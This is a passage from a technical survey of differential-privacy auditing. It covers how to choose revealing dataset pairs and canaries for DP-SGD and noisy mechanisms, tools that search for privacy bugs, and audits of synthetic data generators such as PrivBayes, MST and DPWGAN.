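Black-box auditors have a similar problem even if every batch contains the whole dataset. In the first training step, the other records' gradients are the same in every run. But that step adds random noise, so later steps start from different parameters in each run, and the gradients differ too. *Adversary Instantiation* calls this "intrinsic noise". An auditor who sees every intermediate model and knows the batches can recompute the other records' gradients at each step and subtract them, but an auditor who sees only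 the final model cannot. White-box results fit this explanation. Nasr and colleagues got tight results on ordinary image datasets, and *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) reports that extra training examples made no difference to its white-box audits.

The number of parameters also matters, because in a large model the other gradients mostly point away from the canary's. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, concentrated the canary's whole gradient in one parameter and audited only final models. A gradient of length $C$ spread evenly over $p$ parameters puts about $C/\sqrt{p}$ on each. If the gradients vary independently, a batch of 128 records in a model with a million parameters adds a variance of about $0.0001\,C^2$ to the canary's parameter, which is negligible beside the deliberate noise. (Their own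 rough estimate divides by $p$ instead of $\sqrt{p}$, which makes the interference look even smaller but leads to the same conclusion.)

They also trained a model with only 68 parameters on housing data, in batches of 400. By the same arithmetic, the other records could add a variance of nearly $6C^2$ per step. Putting the canary in a randomly chosen parameter gave a tight audit for the large image models but not for this one. The audit became nearly tight when they first simulated the training and then put the canary in the parameter that moved least.

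If an audit on a large dataset gives a low result because the batches are hidden, that pair of datasets does leak little to anyone who can't see the batches. But the result may instead be low because the auditor saw only part of the training, in which case someone who saw more could recover more information.

### What makes a pair revealing

Ganev and colleagues audited synthetic data generators on a pair of datasets that shows why auditors favour few records. One dataset holds ten copies of the record [0,0,0], and the other holds the same ten records plus one [1,1,1]. The generators count how often each value occurs in each column, add noise to the counts, and produce synthetic rows that match the noisy counts. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) later reused the pair.

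The target record is [1,1,1] because adding it to ten rows of [0,0,0] raises the share of ones in every column from 0 to 1/11. Someone who sees only the synthetic rows can observe proportions but not the original counts, and an eleventh [0,0,0] would change the counts by just as much while leaving the proportions unchanged. Ignoring the noise, a synthetic table of 50 rows, the size Ganev and colleagues used, would have about 4.5 ones per column on average once [1,1,1] is added. If the target joined 1,000 rows of zeros instead of ten, the average would be 0.05, and most synthetic tables would contain no ones.

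An audit that uses only small datasets will miss a leak that appears only with many records. For example, a program that suppresses every count below ten returns the same blank for 3 records as for 4, even if it leaks at larger counts. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that some violations appear only on large inputs, which their method would struggle to find.

The case for few columns is less clear. A wide table gives the attacker more evidence, since the target changes a count in every column. But the generator must divide a fixed privacy budget among those counts, so each one gets more noise. If $k$ columns get equal Gaussian noise under a total guarantee of $\mu$, each column on its own has a guarantee of $\mu/\sqrt{k}$. At the $\mu$ of 0.45 that Ganev and colleagues tested, that is 0.26 per column with three columns and 0.14 with eleven.

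An attacker who combined the columns perfectly would get back to 0.45 in both cases. A narrow table therefore adds no leakage, but it can let an imperfect attack detect more of the leakage that exists. Annamalai and colleagues couldn't tell in advance whether the extra information or the extra noise would matter more, so they tried both three-column tables and the original wide ones. The better choice depended on the generator.

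For DP-SGD, the target's gradient should reach the clipping bound $C$, because the noise is proportional to $C$. A canary whose gradient has length $C/2$ shows only half the available $\mu$. Over many steps, the squares of the $\mu$ values add up, so a canary that reaches the bound for the first quarter of training and contributes nothing afterwards also shows half the available $\mu$.

An auditor who can insert gradients directly can make each one length $C$. An auditor who can insert only a record has less control, because the record's gradient changes as the model learns. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot found that at the start of training, their canary's gradient was smaller in a small image model than in a ResNet, a deeper type of network. A gradient can reach length $C$ more easily when $C$ is lower, and Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially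 Private Machine Learning*, got tighter audits with $C$ at 0.1 or 1 than at 10.

The same reasoning applies to a noisy sum of values between 0 and 1, where the most revealing record is a 1. A value of 1,000 works equally well if the code clips it to 1, and it also reveals when the code fails to clip. *Adversary Instantiation* gives an example without clipping. One dataset contains $2\sigma$ and zeros elsewhere, and its neighbour has $-2\sigma$ in the same place. The sign of the noisy sum then identifies the dataset about 98% of the time, however large $\sigma$ is.

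Annamalai and colleagues also tried repeating the target, so that it appears once in one dataset and twice in the other. They reasoned that the number of copies can be sensitive. Repetition makes no difference to a noisy count, because a second copy adds 1 just as the first did. It can shrink the change in a proportion. Adding a new value to a two-record dataset raises its share from 0 to 1/3, while adding a second copy of an existing value raises its share half as much, from 1/2 to 2/3. In their black-box tests, repetition nearly doubled the measured leakage of one version of PrivBayes and had no effect on another.

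The smallest add/remove pair is an empty dataset and a single record, which leaves no other records to interfere with the target. Replace-one adjacency has no such pair. Real programs often can't run on empty data, and none of the six generators that Annamalai and colleagues audited could. A program that crashes on an empty dataset but not on one record technically violates differential privacy, because the crash identifies the dataset, but the crash gives the auditor no information about the noise. Annamalai and colleagues therefore started from two records, or four for one generator that failed on two.

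Nasr and colleagues describe the first tight audit of DP-SGD, which appeared in *Adversary Instantiation*, as a test of an empty dataset against one record. The paper's procedure is slightly different but has the same effect on the updates. It keeps $n$ random records and labels each one with the untrained model's own output. The model has no error on these records, so their gradients are zero and only the deliberately added noise obscures the canary's gradient.

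This would last for only one step, because the noise moves the parameters and the gradients stop being zero. *Adversary Instantiation* therefore sets the learning rate to zero, so the parameters never move. The privacy guarantee still applies, because it holds for every learning rate, including zero. The auditor must examine the noisy gradients, because the final model is identical to the initial one.

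Annamalai and De Cristofaro found a less extreme version that works for black-box audits. DP-SGD's privacy proof holds for any starting parameters, so they first trained the model without privacy on similar data. The model then already did well on the ordinary records, so their gradients were smaller. In a test on handwritten digit images, the average gradient length in the first step fell from 1.00 to 0.51, and the empirical $\varepsilon$ nearly doubled.

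Giving the other records zero gradient can be the wrong choice if the canary enters only at the first step and the auditor sees only the final model, because every later step adds fresh noise. After 25 steps, the accumulated noise has five times the standard deviation of a single step's noise, so $\mu$ has fallen to a fifth of its first-step value.

Cebere and colleagues simulated a one-parameter model in which the other records prevent this loss. Those records' gradients all push the parameter one way if it is above a threshold and the opposite way if it is below. The threshold lies halfway between the parameter's average values with and without the canary, so the later steps preserve the difference the canary made. The final model leaked as much as the first step had when the batch was large relative to the noise, but less when the batch was small, so having more records in the batch increases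 leakage in this model. Cebere and colleagues point out that the artificial loss function Annamalai built for the same purpose also assumes a large batch, and they doubt that a real canary could steer ordinary training records this well.

### Keeping one crude leak from hiding the rest

Some programs infer each column's possible values from the data. On the pair with ten copies of [0,0,0], such a program includes 1 among the possible values only if the target is present. Any 1 in the output therefore shows with certainty which dataset was used.

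An attack that exploits this makes almost no errors, so the empirical $\varepsilon$ reaches the maximum auditable $\varepsilon$. This would happen whether the noise was correct, half as large as it should be, or missing. The auditor would find one real violation but learn nothing about the rest of the program.

Annamalai and colleagues found this leak in four of the six generators they audited. To check for other leaks, they built pairs in which both datasets had the same domain, meaning the same set of possible values in each column. An auditor can do this by choosing records so that every value occurs in both datasets, which happens automatically when the target record is repeated. If the program accepts a domain as an input, the auditor can also supply one. With the domains matched, the team found that one of the four generators also reused its random seed.

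They also fixed in advance which columns the generator would model together, which let them test the noise alone. Ganev and colleagues did the same. Each restriction leaves something untested. For example, an audit with matching domains can't detect a leaked domain, so a thorough auditor runs the test with both matching and differing domains. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* uses the ten-record pair to audit a complete generator, including its data-dependent choice of columns.

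### Does it matter that nobody has such data?

A reader may ask why a program's behaviour on such extreme inputs matters. Nobody needs a privacy guarantee for ten rows of zeros or trains a model with a learning rate of zero, and *Adversary Instantiation* says that its worst-case dataset is unlikely ever to occur in practice.

Differential privacy's guarantee deliberately covers all data, however odd, so a violation on ten rows of zeros refutes it just as a violation on census data would. Earlier definitions of privacy depended on the dataset. Under k-anonymity, for example, a record counts as private if enough other records resemble it. *Adversary Instantiation* notes that such definitions often failed on data with many columns, where attackers could still extract sensitive information.

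Broken guarantees can also hurt people in ordinary datasets. The domain leak let the attack by Annamalai and colleagues pick out vulnerable records almost perfectly from samples of 1,000 real records.

Extreme pairs also resemble situations that could arise in practice. *Adversary Instantiation* considers a dataset that contains only one type of person, by age, gender or race, and asks whether adding someone from an under-represented group would leak more about that person. A dataset of ten identical records and one different one is a crude, small version of this case.

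Still, the result of such an audit does not estimate the risk on ordinary data. The noisy median leaks its full $\varepsilon$ of 1 on three records but only 0.001 on 1,001 evenly spaced ones, while the noisy count leaks the same amount on both. Converting a worst-case figure into an ordinary one therefore requires knowing how the mechanism responds to different datasets. A hospital that wants to know how exposed its patients are would need to audit on data like its own, and even then it would get only a lower bound on the leakage.

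*Adversary Instantiation* suggests that theorists might be able to prove a better guarantee for DP-SGD that applies only to ordinary data, if someone could capture the intrinsic noise of typical datasets mathematically, but warns that even defining this noise is difficult. Its conclusion is more doubtful because the artificial dataset was only marginally more effective than real ones for an attacker who inserts gradients, although the paper calls the improvement significant in its results section. The later tight audits by Nasr and colleagues on natural data support the doubt. Assuming that the data are ordinary would improve the guarantee very little against an attacker who sees every update.

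## How the pair of datasets is found

For the noisy count and the noisy median, reasoning about sensitivity was enough to find a pair that leaks the full $\varepsilon$. Many programs are too complicated for that, and an auditor looking for bugs can't rely on the proof because the code may not match it. The auditor then has to search for a revealing pair, and there are usually far too many to try them all.

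### Counting the pairs

Suppose a dataset is an ordered list of $n$ records, each with $k$ possible values. There are $k^n$ such lists. Each list has $n(k-1)$ replace-one neighbours, because any of its $n$ records can change to any of the $k-1$ other values. Counting each pair once gives

$$k^n \cdot \frac{n(k-1)}{2}.$$

Ten possible values give 2.25 million pairs at $n = 5$ and $4.5 \times 10^{11}$ at $n = 10$. The auditor can save some work by storing each dataset's outputs and reusing them in every pair that includes it. Even so, at a million runs per second, 10,000 runs on every dataset would take 17 minutes at $n = 5$ and about three years at $n = 10$.

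If the program ignores the order of the records, as a count or a median does, many of these pairs are equivalent, leaving only 32,175 distinct pairs at $n = 5$ and about 2.2 million at $n = 10$. These figures assume only ten possible values per record. A record with ten yes/no columns has 1,024 possible values, so even three unordered records make about $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ pairs.

Testing 2.25 million pairs at 95% confidence each could produce more than 100,000 false alarms. The auditor therefore has to confirm the selected pair on fresh runs, just as it would confirm a threshold chosen from many candidates.

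### Seven fixed patterns

Ding and colleagues skip most of the search and try seven patterns. Their inputs are lists of query answers, not lists of records. For example, [1,1,1,1,1] could stand for the numbers of patients with five different diseases, all equal to 1. Five of the patterns look like this:

| Pattern | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| One above | [1,1,1,1,1] | [2,1,1,1,1] |
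| One above, rest below | [1,1,1,1,1] | [2,0,0,0,0] |
| Half and half | [1,1,1,1,1] | [0,0,0,2,2] |
| All above | [1,1,1,1,1] | [2,2,2,2,2] |
| X shape | [1,1,0,0,0] | [0,0,1,1,1] |

The other two compare [1,1,1,1,1] with [0,1,1,1,1] and with [0,2,2,2,2]. The patterns that change a single number suit a histogram, where each person belongs to one bin. The rest suit lists of queries in which one person can affect every answer. (Replacing one patient with another can raise some counts and lower others.)

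The procedure has four steps:

1. Write out the patterns that suit the program, at lengths 5 and 10.
2. Choose values for any other settings the program needs.
3. Run the program 100,000 times on each list and count how often each of many candidate events occurs.
4. Take the pair and event with the smallest p-value and test them on 500,000 fresh runs per list.

The candidate events depend on the type of output. For a list of numbers, the tool checks whether one entry, the average, the minimum or the maximum falls in some interval. For a list of yes/no answers, it counts the yeses and the answers that differ from those the program would give with no noise. For mixed outputs, it combines the two kinds of event.

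Noisy max shows why one pattern isn't enough. It adds Laplace noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ to each count and reports which noisy count is largest. Adding 1 to every count doesn't change which one is largest, so [1,1,1,1,1] and [2,2,2,2,2] give identical output distributions. To detect any leakage, the auditor needs a pattern that changes the counts relative to one another.

A broken version of noisy max reports the largest noisy value instead of its position, and shifting all the counts together exposes a large privacy loss. At a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1.5, the tool picked [1,1,1,1,1] against [0,0,0,0,0] and the event that the reported value is below 0. With all zeros, this happens when all five noise values are negative, which has probability 1/32. With all ones, all five noise values must be below −1, which is less likely by a factor of $e^{5\varepsilon/2}$, so the true $\varepsilon$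 is 2.5 times the claimed one.

With ten counts, the same event would show a leak of five times the claim, but it would occur only about once in 1,024 runs on the zeros. When testing an $\varepsilon$ of 1.5, the tool ignores events that occur fewer than about 450 times in 100,000 runs, so it would skip this one despite the larger leak.

If the broken version uses exponential noise, which is never negative, the reported value can't be below 1 on the dataset of ones. On the dataset of zeros, it is below 1 about 4% of the time when the claimed $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, so a value below 1 can only have come from the zeros. Ding and colleagues got p-values of zero for every $\varepsilon$ they tested.

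They also tested the sparse vector technique, which adds noise to each count in a list and reports whether the result is above a noisy threshold, stopping after $N$ "above" answers. Researchers have published many incorrect versions. One adds no noise to the counts, so ten equal counts always fall on the same side of the threshold. An output that is half "above" and half "below" can then come from [0,0,0,0,0,2,2,2,2,2] but never from ten ones. The tool found a violation with this pair of lists.

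For correct versions of noisy max and sparse vector, the p-value stopped being small just below the claimed $\varepsilon$, as it should. For some broken programs, the true $\varepsilon$ is known and shows how close the tool came:

| Broken program | Claimed ε | True ε | ε where the p-value rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy max, reports the value (five counts) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sparse vector, noise ignores $N$ | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
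| Sparse vector, noise ignores $N$ | 0.7 | 1.225 | 1.1 |
| Sparse vector, noise ignores $N$ | 1.5 | 2.625 | 2.3 |
| Histogram, noise of scale $\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$ | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

The histogram bug makes the program more private than claimed when the claimed $\varepsilon$ is above 1 and less private when it is below 1, so a developer who tested only at $\varepsilon = 1.5$ would have missed it. Each test at a single value of $\varepsilon$ took at most 23 seconds on a 32-core machine.

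The short lists limit what the tool can measure. One sparse vector variant has no cap on the number of "above" answers and violates every finite $\varepsilon$ if the list is long enough. But with a list of ten counts, its leakage is at most five times the claimed value, because each noisy comparison adds at most half the claimed value. When the claimed value was 0.2, the tool could show only that the true value was above 0.5.

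The extra settings can also hide bugs. For sparse vector, the tool analyses the source code to find a threshold that sends the two lists down different branches, such as a value between 1 and 2 for the "all above" pattern. It also sets $N$ to 1, because that gives the least noise. But the noise should be proportional to $N$, so the tool would pass a program that omits this factor and is therefore correct only at $N = 1$.

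### Small databases spread evenly

The patterns contain only the values 0, 1 and 2. A method that covers a range of values appears in *Differentially Private SQL* (2019), which describes a system for answering database queries privately. Its "stochastic tester" checks the system's basic operations, such as sums and averages, on many tiny databases. The code is public as Google's *DP Stochastic Tester*. It works as follows:

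1. Generate a small database of numbers between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. List all its subsets, down to the empty one, and pair each subset with every subset that has one record fewer.
3. Run the operation many times on each subset and draw a histogram of the outputs.
4. For each pair, check that no bar in one histogram exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the matching bar in the other, plus $\delta$, with a margin for sampling error. Then swap the two and check again.

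The databases come from a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random numbers do. For the fourth point, 4 is written in base 2 as 100, and placing the reversed digits after the point gives binary 0.001, or 1/8. The same procedure gives 4/9 in base 3 and 4/5 in base 5. Subtracting 0.5 from each fraction produces the database [−0.375, −0.056, 0.3].

This database exposed a real bug. The system computed averages by dividing a noisy sum by the exact count. The noise in the sum originally had scale $|U-L|/\varepsilon$, where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest allowed values. The engineers reduced the scale to $\max(|U|,|L|)/\varepsilon$, which is correct for a sum under add/remove. On the range from −0.5 to 0.5 this halved the noise, but the average needed the larger amount to remain private. The tester found the violation by comparing the system's outputs on all three records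 with its outputs on the first two.

*Robustness and testing*, a later account of the same system, reports that Alex Kulesza found the averaging method was not private even with the larger noise. The method divides by the exact count, so the width of the noise depends on the number of records. With two records instead of one, the noise is half as wide and its peak twice as high. If the two averages are close together, the densities near the peak differ by a factor of about 2 however small $\varepsilon$ is, whereas the guarantee at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows a factor of only 1.105.

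The code published by Google (2019) uses 50 databases of three records by default, with 10,000 runs per histogram, which keeps the running time to about 15 minutes at most. A database of $n$ records gives $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ comparisons, so each database gives 12 and the whole test makes 600. The program fails only if more than 30 comparisons (5%) fail. A bug that appears on only two databases can affect at most 24 comparisons, so the program would pass.

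That tolerance matters less for bugs that show up on many inputs. The test suite from Google (2019) checks that the tester rejects deliberately broken programs. One is a sum whose stated $\varepsilon$ is half the true value. Removing any number with an absolute value above 0.25 then leaks more than the stated $\varepsilon$, and about half of all the numbers are that large. Another broken program, a count, returns an error on an empty database. Three of the 12 comparisons for each database involve the empty one and can reveal the bug.

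An even spread is less suitable for programs that leak most on extreme data. If a bug appears only when every value lies in the top or bottom tenth of the range, about 0.8% of three-record databases can trigger it, so a test of 50 databases will probably include none. With ten records, the share falls to one in ten million. For sums, the test suite also sets the allowed range equal to the range of the generated numbers, so a program that fails to enforce its limits would still behave correctly on every test database.

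*Robustness and testing* suggests adding edge cases by hand, such as extreme values and empty databases. Google has a separate list of hand-picked pairs for testing its noisy count, chosen to put the two datasets as far apart as possible. The test on an empty count uses a million samples.

The original tester assumes that each person has one row, and leaves people with many rows to ordinary software tests. *Qrlew* (2024), which describes a tool that rewrites database queries to make them private, applies the same general method to whole users. It builds tables from Halton sequences and creates neighbours by removing all of one user's data. In one test each user has a single row, while in the other the number of rows per user varies around half the size of the table, so removing one user can remove about half the data. Such a pair would be a good way to detect a program's failure to limit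 how much each user contributes.

### Letting an optimiser search

Neither method uses earlier results to choose the next pair. If a pair leaks a little, a similar pair might leak more, and an optimiser can use this to guide its search. *DP-Finder* (Bichsel, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) searches for the two inputs and the output event together.

They first tried to do this exactly, with software that computes the probabilities as formulas and then maximises their ratio. The maximisation ran out of time after six hours on lists of just two numbers. DP-Finder therefore estimates the probabilities from samples:

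1. Pick two neighbouring lists and an event at random.
2. Draw many sets of noise values, and run the program on both lists with the same noise.
3. Turn the estimated leakage into a smooth function of the lists, and let an optimiser adjust them to increase it.
4. Repeat from new starting points, keep the best result, and compute its leakage exactly if possible.

Using the same noise for both lists makes the comparison more precise because much of the random variation cancels out. For the noisy count with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the event "output at most 3", this reduces the variance of the estimated log-ratio about tenfold, so the search needs about a tenth as many runs.

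The smoothing is necessary because an output either belongs to the event or doesn't. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the number of outputs in the event unchanged, which gives the optimiser no direction to move in. DP-Finder replaces a check such as "$E$ equals 0" with $e^{-c^2E^2}$, which is 1 when $E$ is 0 and falls gradually as $E$ moves away from 0. It uses this approximation only during the search, and its last step goes back to the original program.

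In one example, a program compares two numbers with a noisy threshold. The search started from [7.4, 4.7] and [8.1, 4.6] and ended at [49.4, 49.4] and [50.4, 50.4]. The final pair again follows the "all above" pattern, but the optimiser also found where to place the numbers relative to the threshold.

For noisy max with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, DP-Finder found a leak of 0.099, so the proven bound can hardly be improved. For four comparisons with a noisy threshold, it found a leak of only 0.173, while the proven bound was 0.45. Bichsel and colleagues left open whether the bound was loose or the search had missed a larger leak. For the version of the program that they print, the bound was loose and the search had found most of the leakage. Each number changes by at most 1 and gets Laplace noise of scale 20, so each comparison adds at most 0.05 to $\varepsilon$, and four add at most 0.2.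 The noise on the threshold adds nothing more, because it doesn't depend on the data.

DP-Finder needs the source code to fix the noise and smooth the checks. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), by Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, presents a library that only needs to run the program. It separates the choice of datasets from the test that compares their outputs, so an auditor can combine any "dataset finder" with any test. The library has three finders. Grid search tries evenly spaced datasets in a fixed order, and random search draws them independently. The third uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the leakage of untried pairs from the pairs tried so far. After each trial, this finder picks a pair whose predicted leakage is high or very uncertain.

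Kong and colleagues tried the finders on programs that compute a mean but use the exact number of records where they should use a noisy one, much like the averaging method that Kulesza found to be flawed. In the two programs below, the noise has the right scale but the sum is divided by the exact number. Each figure is the average number of trials before the test found a violation, over ten attempts, and 50 means that it never did:

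| Noise in the mean | Test | Gaussian process | Random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Histogram | 8.3 | 10.1 | 50 |
| Laplace | Rényi | 9.5 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Laplace | Hockey-stick | 2.5 | 1.5 | 30.2 |
| Gaussian | Rényi | 3.6 | 1.2 | 11.3 |
| Gaussian | Hockey-stick | 19.1 | 45.6 | 50 |

(The Rényi and hockey-stick tests are named after the measures of difference between distributions that they estimate. Both train a function to tell the outputs apart.) Kong and colleagues write that optimisation sometimes determines whether a search succeeds. The last row supports this, but random search was faster than the Gaussian process in three of the five rows. These bugs are visible on many pairs, so there may be little for the model to learn. Kong and colleagues also point to a proof that, for Gaussian noise in many dimensions, randomly chosen canaries show the maximum leakage with high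 probability.

In Kong and colleagues' comparison, no finder caught any of four broken sparse vector programs within 50 trials, whereas Ding and colleagues needed only a few seconds to catch such bugs. This failure is weak evidence against the finders, because the comparison used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. At that value, Kong and colleagues' tests nearly always missed the same bugs even on a pair known to reveal them. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and with a known pair, the hockey-stick test caught three of the four bugs every time.

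One of those three bugs surprised Kong and colleagues. They had believed the program met its claim, but after the test rejected it, they reread the original analysis and found that the program's true $\varepsilon$ was higher than claimed.

The search does not raise the confidence level to account for repeated trials. Each trial may wrongly flag a correct program with probability up to one third, and the search stops at the first flag, so 50 trials could in theory flag a correct program almost every time. In practice, none of the correct programs tested were flagged, probably because the bounds in each trial are conservative.

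An auditor can also vary the privacy claim being tested. *Group and Attack* (2023) notes that many pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ lead to the same algorithm, for example when two pairs give the Gaussian mechanism the same amount of noise. Refuting the claim for any of these pairs exposes the bug, so a tool can target the claim that is easiest to refute. The resulting tool, Delta-Siege, beat earlier ones in 84% of cases and can be used with any method of choosing datasets.

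### Picking the most exposed record in real data

Sometimes the auditor wants to use a natural dataset, perhaps to learn how exposed real people are, or because the program is a complicated data generator whose worst case isn't apparent. The dataset is then fixed, and the auditor chooses only which record to add or remove. Most records in a large dataset resemble many others and hardly affect the output, so a record chosen at random usually gives a low estimate of the privacy loss.

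A practical approach is to run a short trial attack on each of many candidates. Suppose the auditor takes 100 records and runs the program 64 times for each, flipping a fair coin each time to decide whether to include the record. The auditor then runs a full audit on the record whose presence the attack guessed correctly most often. The trials take 6,400 runs in total, fewer than the 10,000 often used for a full audit of a single pair.

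With so few repetitions, even an attack that is no better than a coin toss on any record will have a measured success rate that varies by about 6 percentage points from record to record. The highest rate among 100 records will typically be 65% or 66%. The full audit therefore needs fresh runs here too.

Chance also affects which record is selected. If one record has a true success rate of 75% and the other 99 are at 50%, the trials will select it more than nine times in ten. If its true rate is 60%, they will select it only about one time in five. Short trials are good at finding a record that is much more exposed than the rest, but they will often miss the most exposed record if the difference is small.

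Even the best choice of record gives the worst case only for that dataset. For example, testing every record in the dataset of 1,001 evenly spaced values would not reveal the noisy median's full leakage.

### What the methods need and how they scale

| Method | What the auditor needs | Growth with the length $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | A way to switch off the noise for yes/no outputs, and the source code if there are extra settings | At most seven pairs at each length |
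| Halton databases | The ability to run the program on lists of numbers | $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ comparisons per database |
| DP-Finder | Source code with bounded loops and noise that doesn't depend on the data | About $2n$ numbers to optimise, plus the event |
| DP-Auditorium | The ability to run the program | A fixed number of trials in a space that grows with $n$ |
| Trial attacks | A realistic dataset and a working attack | Candidates × repetitions × time per run |

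The fixed patterns scale best because they hardly search at all. They rely on the designers' knowledge of how neighbouring inputs can differ, and Kong and colleagues warn that crafted datasets may miss bugs that occur elsewhere. The stochastic tester makes few assumptions about where a bug might be, and pays for it quickly. One database of ten records needs 5,120 comparisons, and one of twenty needs over ten million. (For programs such as a count, where the values don't matter, Google's code can remove records in a single order and make only $n$ comparisons.)

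The optimisers let the auditor fix the number of trials in advance, but the longer the input, the more of the search space those trials leave unexplored. They also work well only if the leakage rises gradually as the pair improves. If a program misbehaves only when some value is exactly 7, nearby values show no increase in leakage, so an optimiser does no better than random guessing, whereas someone reading the code would find the 7 immediately.

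Cebere and colleagues argue that black-box statistical auditing is intractable for complex pipelines. Their 2026 tool, Re:cord-play, takes a "grey-box" approach that also uses information from inside the program.

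## Synthetic data generators audited on a few records

A synthetic data generator turns a table of real records into a table of invented ones with similar statistics, which a hospital or census office can publish in place of the original. Generators work in several stages, so their worst-case pair of neighbouring datasets is hard to derive by reasoning. In 2024, Annamalai and colleagues audited generators using several kinds of small crafted pairs and varied how much the auditor could see. Their results help separate the effect of using a small dataset from the effect of giving the auditor more access.

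### Three generators in six versions

The team chose three of the top five entries from NIST's 2018 competition for private synthetic data. PrivBayes builds a Bayesian network, which links each column to a few others that help predict it. It estimates how often each combination of linked values occurs, adds Laplace noise, and draws synthetic records one column at a time. MST picks pairs of columns that connect all the columns in a tree, favouring strongly related pairs. It counts how often values occur together in each pair (these tables of counts are called marginals), adds Gaussian noise to the counts, and fits a model that reproduces them.

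DPWGAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces synthetic records, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator takes real records as input, so only its training needs clipped gradients and added noise, as in DP-SGD.

The team audited two versions each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN. For MST and DPWGAN, one version was the code submitted to NIST, which experts had checked for privacy violations, and the other came from a newer library (SmartNoise for MST, Synthcity for DPWGAN). For PrivBayes, they used the version in the popular DataSynthesizer library and one from the company Hazy, which is part of the open-source library that *dpart* (2022) describes. PrivBayes has a pure differential privacy guarantee under replace-one adjacency. MST and DPWGAN have add/remove guarantees with a positive $\delta$, and the team scored them with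 the μ-GDP formula.

### The pairs and the attacks

Each experiment used 10,000 runs, which took between 35 minutes and 14 hours depending on the program. The team scored the last 2,000 runs, as described earlier. To see how much the results varied, they also used each block of 2,000 runs in turn as the test set.

The natural datasets had 1,000 records each, from a US census table with 11 columns and a table of San Francisco fire department calls with 10. The team chose the target record by running short trial attacks on 100 candidates, 64 times each. The crafted pairs had only two records besides the target (four for Synthcity's DPWGAN). Some kept all the original columns, and others had three. Some repeated the target, while others used a new one. As described earlier, the team matched the domains and fixed which columns PrivBayes and MST would model together, so these experiments mainly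 tested the noise.

Black-box auditors saw only the synthetic table and used two attacks. The first measures the distance from the target to the closest synthetic record, a check many companies and libraries use to judge privacy. The second, a query attack, counts how many synthetic records match the target on various combinations of columns. A classifier trained on runs with known answers then turns these counts into a guess.

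White-box auditors also saw the fitted model. For PrivBayes, they gave the model's probabilities directly to a classifier. For MST, they subtracted the exact counts in one of the two datasets from the noisy counts and added up the differences. For DPWGAN, they used the discriminator's score for the target. In a last group of DPWGAN tests, the auditor replaced the target's gradient during training with a canary gradient, which was zero except in one parameter, and measured how far the discriminator's parameters moved in that direction.

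### Results at a claimed ε of 4

| Program | 1,000 ordinary records, black-box | Crafted pair, black-box | Crafted pair, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | above 4 | 2.64 | 3.35 |
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer) | above 4 | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| MST (NIST) | about 0 | about 0 | 2.06 |
| MST (SmartNoise) | above 4 | about 0 | 3.22 |
| DPWGAN (NIST) | about 0 | about 0 | 2.88, with inserted gradients |
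| DPWGAN (Synthcity) | above 4 | above 4 | – |

The black-box figures are for the query attack. The domain leak caused its figures above 4 on ordinary records, and the crafted pairs remove that leak. The white-box figures for PrivBayes and MST come from the direct comparison of black-box and white-box attacks, and the DPWGAN figure comes from a separate test of inserted gradients.

The paper's closing summary gives 3.23 for PrivBayes (Hazy), 3.10 for MST (SmartNoise) and 3.02 for DPWGAN (NIST). Annamalai and colleagues don't explain the differences, but none is larger than 0.14. That is small compared with the variation between test blocks, which was 0.35 for PrivBayes (Hazy) at $\varepsilon = 2$.

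A result of 3.35 against a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 4 is about as tight as 2,000 scored runs allow. If the true $\varepsilon$ is 4, an ideal audit of a noisy count would typically report about 3.3 under Laplace noise and, at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, about 3.2 under Gaussian noise. A better attack could therefore have improved little on the audits of PrivBayes (Hazy) and MST (SmartNoise). The audit of NIST's MST fell well short of these values. Annamalai and colleagues suspect that merging rare values in MST hides some of the target's effect, especially at small $\varepsilon$, but both the SmartNoise and NIST versions do this.

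For NIST's DPWGAN, even the white-box attack that used the discriminator's score was loose. Inserted gradients gave 0.56, 1.29, 2.88 and 8.31 at claims of 1, 2, 4 and 10. (A result of 8.31 is possible from so few runs only because of the μ-GDP formula.)

### What the small data added, and what the access added

For PrivBayes (Hazy), the choice of small pair mattered more than the auditor's access to the model. On the three-column pair with a new target, the black-box attack gave 1.38. Repeating the target raised this to 2.64, and letting the auditor see the model raised it to 3.35. For PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer), repetition made almost no difference (4.35 against 4.36). Annamalai and colleagues attribute this to extra steps in each version, such as pre-processing, so an auditor can't assume that the best pair for one version of a generator is the best for another.

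For MST, the crafted pairs did not improve the audit until the auditor could see the model. Annamalai and colleagues concluded that tight audits of generators need both white-box access and worst-case datasets. Their evidence does not quite support this, because they report white-box results only for crafted pairs. A white-box attack on MST might do just as well with 1,000 records. Once the column pairs are fixed, one extra record changes one count in each table by 1, however many other records there are. The auditor can subtract the other records' counts, as with the noisy count.

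A later audit casts doubt on the other half of the conclusion, that white-box access is necessary. In 2026, Ganev and colleagues audited MST and a related generator, AIM, on the pair made of ten copies of [0,0,0], with and without [1,1,1]. They fixed which counts the generators would measure, so MST and AIM behaved identically. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the noise implied a $\mu$ of 0.45. The audit gave 0.43 when the auditor saw both the synthetic rows and the noisy counts. It also gave 0.43 from the synthetic rows alone when the generators measured pairs of columns.

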